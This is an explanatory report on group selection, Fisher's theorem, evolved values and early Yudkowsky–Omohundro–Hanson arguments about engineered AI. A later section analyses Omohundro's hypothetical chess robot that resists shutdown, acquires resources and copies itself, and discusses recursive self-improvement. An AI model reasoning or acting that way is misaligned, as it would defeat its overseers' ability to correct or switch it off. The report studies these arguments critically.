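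The experiment began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorn chickens. Muir housed the daughters of each cock together in one cage and selected or rejected the whole family (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996). A hen that killed her sisters therefore reduced her own family's chance of being bred. Even half-sisters share a quarter of their genes by descent, so the cagemates were much more closely related than strangers would be, and relatedness helps altruism spread.

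| Measure in the selected line | Early figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Annual deaths | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival in the year | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen originally housed | 91 | 237 |
| Egg mass per hen | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Yudkowsky gave slightly different numbers, with survival rising from 160 to 348 days and egg mass from 5.3 to 13.3 kg, but the differences don't affect the argument. He also wrote that the change took six generations. Muir's figures for deaths run from the second generation to the sixth, and most of the gain in survival had come by the third.

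The hens' egg production nearly tripled, almost entirely because they survived about twice as long and each living hen laid about 31% more eggs per day. The weight of an egg did not change.

Muir also kept an unselected control line, but he housed its hens one to a cage, where no other hens could peck them. Their annual death rate was 9.1%, about the same as that of the selected hens housed in groups. This comparison by itself can't rule out that better care over the years explains part of the fall in deaths.

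A comparison at 58 weeks of age is better evidence that the hens had changed genetically. In Yudkowsky's summary, 20% of the selected hens had died by then, compared with 54% of the control line and 89% of a commercial line with untrimmed beaks. In *Breeding Gentler Laying Hens that Still Produce Eggs to Industry Standard*, Durham (2009) reports the same 20% mortality for selected hens in communal cages, and that their egg production met the industry's standard.

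The commercial line's 89% fits the claim that ordinary breeding had made hens more dangerous to each other, but does not prove it, because the lines had different ancestors and breeding histories. Maijala (1984), in *Importance of genetic progress and of selection experiments in poultry*, found that breeders had raised egg yields while the birds' ability to survive had declined or stayed the same. Muir also notes that many breeders measured hens housed singly, and a hen alone in a cage cannot raise her score by bullying. For these breeders, the likelier explanation is that the test did not select against aggression, so aggression could increase along with some other trait that helped hens lay.

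A popular version of the story, from ProSocial World (2016), leaves out this complication. It describes two parallel experiments, one that bred from the best hen in each cage and produced "psychopaths", and one that bred from the best cages. Muir's 1996 abstract mentions an unselected control, but no line bred from the best individual in each cage. The retelling's 160% rise in egg production does match the increase Muir reported, from 91 to 237 eggs.

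### How often breeding goes wrong

Yudkowsky wrote that selective breeding often works. Milk output per cow in the United States doubled between 1905 and 1965 and then doubled again, though better feed and care presumably contributed. A reader of *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You* thought the hens were a misleading example because they live in unusually cramped cages. The reader wrote that breeders of cows, apples and wheat generally ignore effects on neighbors, and that yields rise reliably every year.

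This is a good objection to treating the hens as typical, and it helps explain when breeding is likely to fail. A breeder who measures each cow's milk gets more milk, and the measure misses little if the cow doesn't produce it at other cows' expense. Measuring eggs per hen misses the eggs that other hens would have laid if they had lived. Muir still selected for egg production, but he measured and bred whole families. Another reader told of a Swedish researcher who tried to raise wheat yields by planting the biggest kernels and after five generations had stalks with only six giant kernels each. If the story is true, selecting for kernel size reduced the yield.

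### The comparison with Enron

Yudkowsky took the hen experiment from a blog called GreyThumb, whose author had compared the experiment to Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Under its chief executive, Jeff Skilling, Enron rated its employees every year, fired the lowest 10% and gave the best performers large raises and bonuses. According to the blog, traders could improve their ratings by cheating or exploiting their colleagues, so the company selected for aggression and dishonesty, much as hen breeders had selected for pecking.

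The comparison is a useful warning about measuring individuals when the result depends on how they work together, but it is a weak example of natural selection. Firing some traders doesn't change how many descendants inherit a tendency to cheat, and the remaining traders could learn to cheat within a year. One reader remarked that bad incentives explain the case without evolution. The blog's author also gave no measurements of aggression at Enron before and after the rating system, or at a similar company without one, so the claim lacks evidence like Muir's comparison of lines.

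### Optimism disguised as an argument

Yudkowsky applied these lessons to AI in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, published in August 2008. He argued that a human brain searches for plans that the person will like. In a tribe facing a food shortage, someone may suggest that each couple have only one child. Nobody suggests that everyone have as many children as possible and eat each other's daughters, because that plan ranks so low by human standards that it does not come to mind.

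A mutation for eating others' young may be about as simple as one for restrained breeding, and whichever leaves more copies will spread, whether or not people find it appealing. Yudkowsky thought the earlier biologists had started with a picture of nature they found beautiful and then looked for a way natural selection might produce it. Group selection gave them a respectable argument, but they did not ask what else it might produce.

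He wrote that in his work on AI he occasionally met people who openly assumed an AI would do what they themselves would do. When people learn that an AI need not think as they do, he wrote, they usually find a reason why *any* AI would reach the conclusion they already had, instead of discarding their forecast and starting again. He traced this habit to human politics, in which people gained by persuading others that the tribe's interests required what they wanted for themselves.

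As history, this account is mostly conjecture. Yudkowsky cited no letters, notes or early drafts to show that Wynne-Edwards or the others began with an aesthetic preference. They may have started from a real observation, that many animals have few young, and chosen the wrong explanation. Yudkowsky also called the beetles' cannibalism "massively obvious in retrospect", but that does not show that an unbiased biologist would have predicted it. The evidence on what the beetles actually did is also mixed, which makes the result less obvious than he claimed.

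The advice is sounder than the history used to support it. Someone who predicts that a process will produce a good result should identify what the process rewards, then look for unpleasant ways to get the same reward. Doing this for Wade's small populations would have revealed fewer eggs, slower growth and cannibalism as possibilities before the experiment began. The same test applies to predictions of bad results. Anyone who concluded from Wade's experiment that group selection always breeds cannibals would be wrong about Muir's hens.

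A breeder's wishes affect the animals because the breeder decides which ones reproduce, but the biologists' wishes had no influence on wild predators. If an AI's builders choose what to reward, they have an influence similar to a breeder's and can have some basis for hoping that it will behave well. This is one reason later writers used breeding as a model for training AI. The builders would still have to check, as Muir did by counting dead hens in shared cages, whether their measure leaves out some of the harm.

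## What natural selection favours and what evolved creatures want

Wynne-Edwards and his contemporaries misjudged what natural selection would produce in predators. Selection can lower a population's average fitness generation after generation, so the more common assumption that it always raises average fitness is also wrong. Evolved creatures also don't generally want to be fit, and Yudkowsky based one of his main arguments about AI on that fact.

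### Selection that lowers average fitness

Suppose that animals meet in random pairs and that each animal inherits a tendency either to cooperate or to defect. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every animal reproduce alone. The number of offspring it leaves depends on its own behavior and its partner's:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator leaves | 3 | 0 |
| Defector leaves | 5 | 1 |

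If cooperators make up a share p of the population, a cooperator leaves 3p offspring on average and a defector leaves 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defectors are ahead by 1 + p, so they spread whatever the value of p. The average for the whole population is

p × 3p + (1 − p)(1 + 4p) = 1 + 3p − p².

The average payoff falls steadily from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when nobody does. A population that starts with 99% cooperators has more than 99% defectors after 13 generations. An animal always does better by defecting, but it takes more from a cooperating partner than it gains. The unrestrained foxes displaced the restrained ones within a group in the same way.

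The population in this example ends up at a constant size. If two defectors left only 0.9 offspring each, defectors would still take over, and the population would then shrink by a tenth each generation until it died out.

### Sex ratios, selfish genes and extinction

In *Evolving to Extinction* (16 November 2007), Yudkowsky described several ways this might happen in nature. He began by asking why most species have about as many males as females, when one male can father the young of many females. If each mother has three daughters and one son instead of two of each, her group will have 50% more grandchildren and 125% more great-grandchildren. But every child has one father and one mother, so all the males together contribute as many genes to the next generation as all the females. If there is one male for every ten females, a son leaves on average ten times as many offspring as a daughter.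 A mother who bears only sons then spreads her genes faster than her neighbors, and the surplus of females disappears.

Some mice carry a gene on the Y chromosome that makes all their offspring male. Every son inherits the gene, so it leaves twice as many copies as the normal version. If one male in a thousand carries it at first and all males father equally many young, about half the males carry it after 10 generations, and only a quarter of newborns are female. After 20 generations, about one newborn in 2,100 is female. Yudkowsky mentioned speculation that selection among separate groups of mice keeps the gene rare. His argument about sex ratios also suggests that a gene elsewhere in the genome that blocked this effect would spread quickly if it arose, because daughters leave more offspring than sons do as females become scarce.

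Other genes spread by copying themselves to new places in the DNA. According to Yudkowsky, these make up about half the maize genome, and one human example, the 300-base Alu sequence, occurs between 300,000 and a million times, making up 3% to 10% of the human genome. Such genes cause extra mutations, most of them harmful, but remain common because they are good at making copies.

A gene that helps its bearers can also doom their species. Yudkowsky imagined a mechanism that copies DNA without errors. Its bearers avoid harmful mutations, and their descendants can still inherit useful ones that arise in other animals. The mechanism therefore spreads until every member of the species has it, and new mutations stop. When an ice age arrives ten thousand years later, the species has no new variation to help it adapt.

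These cases show that selection can drive a species to extinction, but not how often it does. Yudkowsky did not know whether anyone had ever observed a disease evolving to extinction, though he thought it had probably happened many times. His least convincing example was humanity's slow response to threats to its own survival. He cited experiments in which 85% of people helped a student who seemed to be having a seizure when they were alone, but only 31% when there were five bystanders. He speculated that people hesitate because our ancestors evolved to wait for someone else to step forward, but the experiments do not show this.

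### A criterion that selection does not maximize

Six days earlier, in *Fake Optimization Criteria*, Yudkowsky had written that natural selection doesn't maximize inclusive genetic fitness because "it's not that smart". Inclusive genetic fitness is how well a gene or organism spreads copies of its genes, including copies in relatives. He still thought natural selection was the best available case for learning what a goal implies.

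People can argue from almost any goal to almost any policy. An inquisitor, for example, can explain why God's infinite love requires burning someone at the stake. It is hard to prove that he is rationalizing, because human motives are mixed and nobody can test what policy his stated goal would lead to on its own. Natural selection comes close to such a test because it has no compassion, politics or taste to distort the result. A biologist can predict what selection for small populations will produce in beetles, then check the prediction against the beetles that result.

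He overstated the purity of the test when he said that selection's output is guaranteed to have been optimized only for inclusive genetic fitness. Chance and mutation also shape organisms. "Optimized for fitness" is also ambiguous unless the writer specifies whose fitness is meant, because a gene can spread at the expense of others in the same organism. For example, the mouse gene that eliminates daughters is very fit itself, but harms the other genes in the same mouse once females are scarce.

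### What Fisher's theorem proves

In 1930 the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. It holds that the increase in average fitness due to natural selection equals the genetic variance in fitness. Variance measures how widely a quantity is spread around its average, and here it includes only the differences in fitness that come from adding up the average effects of genes. Because variance is never negative, natural selection by itself never lowers average fitness.

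This seems to contradict the example of the defectors, but a single generation shows that it doesn't. Start with 90% cooperators. They leave 2.7 offspring each and defectors leave 4.6, for an average of 2.89. In the next generation, the cooperators' share is 0.9 × 2.7/2.89, or about 84.1%. If each type went on leaving as many offspring as before, the average would rise to 3.00, because more animals now belong to the more fertile type. The theorem describes this rise of 0.11. The variance in fitness is 0.9 × 0.1 × (4.6 − 2.7)², or about 0.325, and dividing by the average of 2.89 gives 0.112. (The division is necessary because the example counts offspring instead of measuring fitness relative to the average.)

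But each type does not go on leaving as many offspring as before. With fewer cooperators to meet, cooperators now leave 2.52 offspring and defectors 4.36, so the actual average is 2.82. Selection has raised average fitness by 0.11, and the worse company has lowered it by 0.19. *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, a 2026 paper, writes the general result as

Δw̄ = b·Δp + p′·Δb.

Here w̄ is average fitness, b stands for a baseline and the genes' effects on fitness, and p and p′ are the genes' frequencies in the current generation and the next. Fisher's theorem concerns only the first term.

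The theorem therefore does not prove that populations become fitter or approach the best possible design. According to *The purpose of adaptation* (Gardner, 2017), biologists long read it as a claim about the total change in average fitness. They accepted it uncritically at first, then rejected it decades later when simple models showed that average fitness can fall. In 1972 the American researcher George Price established that Fisher's mathematics was sound, but he was disappointed that it did not show more.

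Fisher had never claimed that average fitness always rises. Ten pages after the theorem, he gave an equation for the total change:

dM/dt = W − D − M/C,

where M is average fitness, measured as the rate at which the population grows, W is the genetic variance in fitness, D is the "deterioration of the environment", and M/C represents the effect of crowding, with C a constant. The equation allows for the obvious fact that most populations are not growing most of the time. Fisher thought that the evolution of other species probably did more than changes in climate to make an environment worse. Rabbits that become better at escaping, for example, are part of the deterioration of a fox's environment.

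### Can biologists treat organisms as maximizers?

Biologists now disagree about whether the part of the change that Fisher isolated is useful to them. In *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* (2020), the Oxford biologist Alan Grafen writes that most mathematical population geneticists think its biological significance has yet to be shown. He disagrees. Darwin argued that selection improves organisms, and anyone who wants to state this mathematically must separate selection's effect from everything else that changes fitness. Grafen complains that Fisher's critics offer no other way to do this. He also found that Fisher's definition does not count the rise in average fitness that selection against extreme versions of a trait can cause.

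In a larger project he calls formal Darwinism, Grafen aims to justify biologists' habit of treating an organism as if it were trying to maximize its fitness. He looks for mathematical links between changes in gene frequencies and an agent's choice of the best available option. If some organisms come closer to the best option than others, the genes associated with their success should spread, and if all of them choose it, selection should not change gene frequencies.

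Gardner defends the same habit by pointing to its results. Researchers work out what an organism would do if it were perfectly suited to its surroundings, and compare this with what it actually does. They know that real organisms are imperfect, but a large mismatch usually means they have misunderstood something about the animal. In the example of the defectors, someone who assumes that each animal maximizes its own fitness correctly predicts that defection will spread, while someone who assumes that animals act for the good of the population predicts the opposite. When relatives interact, an animal seems designed to maximize its inclusive fitness rather than its own number of offspring.

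The philosopher Samir Okasha, in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), accepts that treating organisms as agents can be useful, but he doubts that the mathematics justifies it in general. He argues that Grafen's results do not extend to cases where the best behavior depends on what others do, and that they deal poorly with genetic constraints that can lower a population's fitness. Okasha and Paternotte had been "broadly sympathetic" to Grafen's project in an earlier paper, *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*.

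A change to the table of offspring illustrates the first problem. If a cooperator leaves 1 offspring after meeting a defector, and two defectors leave none, then cooperators average 1 + 2p offspring and defectors 5p. Neither behavior is always better, since defection leaves more offspring when more than a third of the animals cooperate, and cooperation does when fewer do. The population settles at one third cooperators, where both types average about 1.67 offspring, far below the 3 that universal cooperation would give.

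Genetic constraints can arise because organisms pass on individual genes, not whole combinations of them. If the fittest animals carry two different versions of a gene, only half the young of two such animals will have both versions. The fittest type therefore cannot make up the whole population, however strongly selection favors it.

Okasha also thinks that something should be called an agent only if its parts serve a common purpose. Organisms usually meet this condition better than genes or groups do, but a mouse with a gene that eliminates daughters meets it less well, because the gene spreads to the detriment of the mouse's other genes. Treating organisms as maximizers is therefore a good guide to many of their traits, but biologists have to check that its assumptions hold.

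### Taste buds and screwdrivers

Even a perfect fit between an animal's traits and its surroundings would not show that the animal cares about fitness. Tooby and Cosmides wrote that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An organism behaves in ways that helped its ancestors reproduce, and it may continue after the behavior stops helping. Yudkowsky took the title of *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (11 November 2007) from Tooby and Cosmides's remark.

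His main example was the taste for sugar and fat, which evolved when both were scarce. Ice cream now contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could find, and people with plenty to eat still enjoy it. Someone whose only goal was to spread their genes would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* adds that if taste buds were geared to fitness, a person with too many calories and too few micronutrients would find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

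Yudkowsky compared evolved traits to a screwdriver. A designer made the tool to drive screws, but that purpose remained in the designer's head. A Phillips screwdriver won't change shape to fit a flat-head screw, and it may slip and cut someone's hand. Similarly, a taste bud exists because, over many generations, people who liked sugar had more children. The taste bud is only a molecular sensor connected to circuits that make a person want more of the same food. In a rich country, it may lead the person to gain weight, get fewer dates and have fewer children, the opposite of the effect that made it common.

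A chess computer also does nothing but execute instructions, yet people rightly say that it is trying to win, because it searches for a new way to win when it reaches an unfamiliar position. A person's sense of taste, by contrast, doesn't search for a new way to have grandchildren once food is plentiful.

This distinction also reconciles Yudkowsky with Gardner, who says organisms look as if they were designed to maximize fitness. Gardner is explaining which traits selection favours, and his claim does not require organisms to have fitness as a goal. Describing an organism as maximizing fitness and describing it as pursuing its own goals lead to similar predictions in the environment where a trait evolved, but can lead to opposite predictions elsewhere.

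### Why people don't want inclusive fitness

Contraception makes the gap especially clear, because it lets people have sex while preventing the result that made sexual desire common. In *Thou Art Godshatter* (13 November 2007), Yudkowsky observed that people feel no instinctive disgust at condoms and that sex gives pleasure whether or not it could lead to a child. The example shows only that sexual desire doesn't depend on the prospect of offspring. Contraception doesn't always reduce reproduction, since a couple who space out their children may raise more of them.

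Yudkowsky then asked why evolution had not produced people who care only about inclusive genetic fitness. Such people would have sex only to reproduce. After menopause, a woman would look after her grandchildren until she became a burden on the family's resources, and would then kill herself. Answering the objection that a creature without hunger would starve, Yudkowsky argued that it would eat if it wanted to reproduce and knew that this required food. It would also investigate the world without curiosity if it knew that investigation tended to be useful.

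His main explanation was the order in which brains evolved. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. An animal that eats sugary fruit in autumn may store fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. It cannot work this out, but if the fruit tastes good, it only has to learn how to get more. Selection therefore produced many rewards that came soon after behaviors that were linked to reproduction in the long run, such as eating, mating, forming alliances and helping siblings.

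When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get these existing rewards. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes an everyday example: evolution supplied the hunger, and a person worked out how to open the fridge and take out some cheese. (From 2019 onward, other writers used the same gap to predict what trained AI systems would want.)

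An engineer who built a planning brain could replace all its rewards with one goal and a list of facts about how to achieve it. Natural selection can't do this in one step. A gene that made an animal want genetic success would be useless if the animal didn't know what contributes to it, and harmful if it weakened hunger before the animal had that knowledge. The old system of rewards can persist, like the backward retina, because the intermediate stages on the way to a better one would be worse.

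Inclusive genetic fitness is also a hard goal to represent. Nobody had the concept before the 20th century, and it is easy to misunderstand even now. People share about 95% of their genes with chimpanzees, by the figure Yudkowsky used, but a chimpanzee does not count as a close relative because kinship here depends on sharing the genes that vary within a species, as a brother and sister often do. A prehistoric human who tried to maximize inclusive fitness would also have needed to know, for example, when generosity to strangers is repaid.

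This doesn't explain why people lack a simpler goal, such as having as many surviving children as possible. Anyone who can recognize a child can understand that goal. A likely reason is that before effective contraception, sexual desire and love for children already led to roughly the same result, so a separate wish for a large family would have added little.

The desire for children may matter more now. If 1% of people inherited a strong desire for children that gave them 10% more offspring than everyone else, they would still be only 1.3% of the population after three generations. They would reach half after about 48 generations, or 1,200 years. Yudkowsky thought that a billion more years of natural selection might produce creatures that pursue fitness alone. A reply to the Overcoming Bias post *On Evolved Values* (2021) agrees that evolution seems likely to produce beings that consciously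 pursue their long-run fitness, but cautions that fitness is not the same as having more descendants, since relatives count too, and that the right measure for future beings would depend on how they reproduce.

### Many values, with no single source

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky wrote that evolution's single criterion had splintered into "a thousand shards of desire". People love sugar, sex, music, friends, children and learning for their own sake. He was glad, because he saw no appeal in a future full of efficient replicators.

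Yudkowsky argued in *Value is Fragile*, published on 29 January 2009, that if human values are the product of one species' particular history, an AI will not arrive at them simply by being intelligent. An equally intelligent mind with a different history could want something else, and its reasoning would not necessarily change that. He therefore expected a future to contain almost nothing of worth unless it was shaped by goals that carried over human morality in detail.

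Yudkowsky also made a stronger claim, that losing even one important value could ruin everything. The Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* compares this to a phone number. Dialing nine of the ten digits correctly doesn't reach someone who is 90% similar to your friend. If an AI preserved every human value except the love of novelty, it might fill the future with people who replay one ideal experience forever. Eleven days before making this claim, Yudkowsky had argued in *In Praise of Boredom* that losing sympathy, boredom or consciousness would do the most damage.

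Evolutionary history supports the claim that human values are numerous, but it doesn't show that they are fragile in this sense. A future without humor would be poorer, but few people would call it worthless, and Yudkowsky himself said that not every loss would be fatal. Whether a particular loss would ruin the future depends on how the remaining values work together, which we can't determine from how those values originated.

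Nor are all human values equally accidental. In the comments on *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky estimated how likely other minds were to share three human traits. He compared an alien species that had evolved naturally with a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical AI that cares only about making paperclips:

| Trait | Evolved aliens | Paperclip maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| Something like pleasure and pain | High | Medium |
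| Boredom that seeks steady novelty | Medium | Low |
| A sense of humor | Low | Low |

He thought aliens would probably feel pleasure and pain, because natural selection can more easily produce learning from rewards than reasoning about consequences. In the post, he had written that most possible minds with a fixed goal would explore only as much as was efficient, then mostly repeat the best thing they had found. Some readers thought he had underestimated boredom, since almost any goal is easier to achieve for a mind that keeps exploring. Exploring as a means to an end may well be common, but such a mind would stop once exploring no longer helped, whereas a person can tire of something that still works.

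### Love from a process without love

Yudkowsky had already taken up the happier side of this history in *The Gift We Give To Tomorrow*, a dialogue published on 17 July 2008 about how a process that lets elephants starve could produce creatures capable of love. Its first answer is that a mother's children share her genes, so genes that make her care for them can spread. But mothers also love adopted children, and they love their children for their own sake. As with sugar and contraception, selection favoured the feeling because of its effect on reproduction, even though reproduction is not what the mother cares about when she loves her child.

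Natural selection could also favour friendship between unrelated people, because hunter-gatherers dealt with the same people again and again, and those with reliable allies did better. People learned to tell true friends from those who would leave in hard times, which made real loyalty more valuable than pretended loyalty.

The explanation is weakest for Gandhi, who tried to serve people whether or not they served him. The dialogue attributes his conduct to a capacity for moral argument, which evolved in tribal politics, combined with empathy, a sense of fairness and a preference for simple principles. The doubting speaker objects that this could explain any human behavior at all. The objection is good, and replying that Gandhi's conduct must have had *some* cause doesn't answer it. The accounts of parental love and friendship are better because they identify who benefited and how.

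The doubter still finds it an amazing coincidence that evolution produced something as good as love. Yudkowsky answers that people judge the result by values that evolution gave them, and that creatures with other values would have been just as pleased with their own. The dialogue settles on the term "moral miracle" for something wonderful by human standards that needs no special physical explanation.

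When Robin Hanson asked in the comments on *Value is Fragile* whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values, Yudkowsky referred him to this answer. It explains why people should not be surprised to approve of their own values, but it doesn't establish how often evolution would produce values that humans could approve of. His estimates for the aliens imply that this could happen more than once. Any species that raises helpless young and depends on lasting alliances might evolve something like love, but a paperclip maximizer would have no history of either.

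## 2008 to 2012: which features were expected in engineered AI

By 2008 Yudkowsky had described natural selection as powerful, slow, shortsighted and without goodwill. He expected an engineered AI to share only some of these features. Roughly, he thought it could have natural selection's power and lack of concern for people without the limits that make selection slow.

Yudkowsky's reasons are spread over several texts. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the 2008 posts in which the two argued about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. Yudkowsky's posts from the weeks of that debate include *Failure By Analogy*, on comparisons between machines and living things, and *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, on attempts to build AI without understanding it. For a third post, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, on programs that rewrite themselves, this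 report relies on a LessWrong summary. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) reached some similar conclusions without relying on evolution.

| Feature of natural selection | Expected in AI? | Where | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human motives | Yes, unless someone adds them | Yudkowsky's 2001 and 2006 texts | Human motives come from human ancestry |
| Indifference to people | Yes, unless its goals cover them | Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter | Intelligence does not supply concern for people |
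| Power over outcomes | Yes, and eventually more | Hanson and Yudkowsky | A designed search can beat an accidental one |
| Designs nobody intended | Only if the builders don't understand their method | *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* | They can't foresee what it will produce |
| Slowness | No | *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You*; Hanson and Yudkowsky | Computers are fast and need not wait for generations |
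| Lack of foresight | No | *Thou Art Godshatter*; Omohundro | A planner predicts consequences before acting |
| Change by small working steps | No | *Failure By Analogy* | A designer can change many parts at once |
| Inability to improve its own method | No | Hanson and Yudkowsky; the *Recursive Self-Improvement* summary | An AI could rewrite the code that does the improving |

### Motives, power and unintended designs

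The first two expectations go back to Yudkowsky's argument that it took a long history of selection to produce spite, envy and kindness. A machine without that history would have them only if they had another source, such as its builders.

MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warned that AIs developed under evolutionary pressure would have values that maximized reproductive fitness, and would rather spend resources on reproducing than on supporting humans. The human case does not support a claim this strong, since people also evolved under such pressure and yet use contraception. Programs bred to copy themselves might likewise end up with a mixture of desires that led to copying in the environment where they were bred. They could still neglect people, but they would not necessarily want to reproduce.

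The expectation that engineered AI would be powerful rests on a comparison between natural selection and human designers. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky noted that natural selection started by accident and that nothing had optimized it beforehand, so he thought it remarkable that it worked at all. Human designers are far faster because natural selection spent millions of years shaping their brains. An AI deliberately built to design things could be faster still. This is a reason to expect the power to grow, but it doesn't show by how much.

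Yudkowsky thought that whether an AI would contain designs nobody intended depended on how people built it. *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* begins with a man who admires neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky told him that ignorance is a fact about the person and cannot be what makes the network work. Even if the man built an AI this way, he could not predict a good result, and for all he knew it would "go out and slaughter orphans".

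The post lists five ways in which people hoped to get AI without understanding intelligence: running neural networks on a computer as fast as the brain, waiting for the internet to become complex enough, typing in a huge number of common-sense facts, copying a brain piece by piece, and evolving an AI. Yudkowsky granted that the last two would eventually work, though evolving an AI might take a computer the size of the Moon and the simulation of a quintillion planets. He objected that the builders would not know what they were getting, the same concern behind his 2006 warning about accretion.

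A reader answered that most researchers had already moved on to statistical learning. Yudkowsky agreed that much of the field had improved, because people who use statistical methods can often say what kind of regularity their methods exploit. He thought the projects aiming at general AI were the ones that still trusted mysterious algorithms.

### A chess robot that resists being switched off

Animals avoid death because the ones that avoided it left more offspring. Omohundro argued that a machine with almost any goal would also try to keep running, even though it had no ancestors, because running would help it achieve the goal. His example is a robot built only to play chess. It can't play once someone has turned it off, so without special precautions it would resist. He expected it to acquire resources and copy itself onto other machines for similar reasons.

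Suppose the robot expects to play 1,000 more games if it stays on, but there is a 10% chance that someone will turn it off before the first one. That risk reduces the number of games it will play by 100 on average, so the robot does better by removing the risk if this takes less effort than playing 100 games. This reasoning doesn't depend on the robot feeling fear or having evolved from ancestors.

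Omohundro used the word "drives" for tendencies that would be present unless somebody explicitly counteracted them. He expected them in sufficiently advanced AI "of any design", and argued that goal-seeking systems would tend to model their own operation and improve themselves.

An evolved fear of death and a calculated wish to keep running can lead to different behavior. The fear can outlast its usefulness, as the taste for sugar has. But if a robot's goal is for as much chess as possible to be played, no matter who plays it, the robot should stop resisting shutdown when its owners are about to replace it with a faster player.

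Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that plan far enough ahead for a shutdown to matter, not to a program that computes one answer and stops. He weakened the hope Yudkowsky had drawn in 2001 from the absence of evolved selfishness in AI, but he did not show that every useful AI would resist its owners. *The Selfish Machine*, a later paper on evolution and AI, describes his argument as one of two main replies to people who think machines will not seek power because they did not evolve.

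### Why slowness matters

Yudkowsky's clearest remark on speed is in *Conjuring An Evolution To Serve You*, his 2007 warning about selective breeding. He told readers to be thankful that natural selection takes a million years to do anything complicated, because otherwise it would be "bloody scary". Natural selection had produced brains and the molecular machinery of cells, which human engineers could not yet match, without any morality. If something equally unscrupulous could use such technology in real time, he wrote, he would put everything else aside and work out how to kill it.

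He pointed to bacteria, whose generations are so short that they evolve resistance to antibiotics within decades. A reader added a story about scale insects, a pest of citrus trees. Farmers put tents over the trees and pumped in cyanide. Within about five years, according to the reader, some insects sat still and held their breath for half an hour whenever anything startled them.

The remark about slowness connects natural selection to AI risk more directly than *An Alien God* does. People can live with an indifferent process that takes a million years, because they have time to respond to most of what it does. An equally indifferent AI working at computer speed would leave them much less time. The case for danger still depends on the argument about indifference, though, since a fast process whose criterion included people's interests would help them greatly.

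Yudkowsky didn't think running natural selection on a computer would produce this speed any time soon. Evolutionary programs had designed a radio antenna better than a human design, but he thought they failed on problems with many more than about 57 elements, where the number of combinations becomes enormous. They rarely beat simpler methods such as beam search, which keeps a short list of the best partial solutions and extends each one. When a reader of *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* objected that he had the mathematics of sexual populations wrong, he replied that he had based his estimate of evolution's slowness on how long it had taken on Earth, not on a calculation.

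### Planning and redesign

In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky wrote that natural selection "sort-of reasons consequentially", but only from consequences that actually happen. A harmful variant has to be born and fail to reproduce before it becomes rarer, while a chess program can reject a losing move without playing it. Foresight makes an AI more efficient than natural selection, but it also creates the problem with Omohundro's robot, which resists a shutdown that has not happened yet.

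Natural selection proceeds by small steps that must each work, which keeps the retina backward and can also leave organisms with poor materials. In *Failure By Analogy*, Yudkowsky gave the example that weak van der Waals forces help hold proteins together, while much stronger covalent bonds hold silicon together. He suspected that brains, too, might consist of neurons only because nothing else was available, even where a two-gigahertz processor would do the work better. An engineer can start with the processor, so Yudkowsky saw no reason for an AI to look like a brain inside.

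### Improving the method of improvement

Natural selection improves wings and eyes, but it very rarely changes how natural selection works. In the debate, Yudkowsky counted sex, cells and DNA among the few exceptions. He thought any clever programmer would come up with ideas like these, such as recombining genes at random, in the first ten minutes. Similarly, people have invented science and writing, but nobody has yet redesigned the human brain. An AI that understood its own code could rewrite all of it, including the part that makes the improvements.

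The *Recursive Self-Improvement* summary concludes from this that a process that can improve other processes, if turned on itself, should either stall or "FOOM", meaning shoot far ahead. Progress at anything like a human pace would be extremely unlikely.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with two examples. In one, a man buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 interest every year. He has slightly more to spend, but his income does not keep growing. It grows exponentially only if he reinvests the interest. In the other, the speed of computer chips grows exponentially with the amount of time researchers have spent thinking. Now suppose that the researchers are themselves programs running on the latest chips. If y is the thinking time they have accumulated and t is ordinary time, then in suitable units

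dy/dt = e^y, so y = −ln(C − t),

where C is a constant. The thinking time becomes infinite when t reaches C. If the first doubling of chip speed takes 18 months, the next takes 9, the one after that 4.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months. Yudkowsky said plainly that this was not realistic, since physics limits computation. He wanted to show how much a growth curve changes when the output feeds back into the work.

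The equations do not by themselves support a choice between stalling and shooting ahead. If progress per year is proportional to the square root of what has already been achieved, so that dy/dt = √y and y starts at 1, the solution is

y = (1 + t/2)².

This gives 36 after 10 years and 2,601 after 100, which is steady growth. Yudkowsky knew weak returns give slow growth, and he told Hanson most AIs would not take off. He thought few systems would happen to fall in the range that resembles human progress, but how many do depends on how hard each improvement is to find.

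His evidence on this point came from evolution. He argued that selection pressure on the human lineage had been roughly constant, and that each further gain in intelligence had not taken exponentially more time. He admitted that the comparison was "mere analogic reasoning" and useful at best for qualitative predictions.

### Hanson's replies

Hanson called Yudkowsky's model of the researchers "extremely stark" and noted that it left out items that even the simplest models of economic growth usually include. He looked instead at people who had tried to use tools to make better tools. The American engineer Douglas Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers were unusually good for this, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed. The team's tools had not made it radically more productive,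 even at improving tools. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

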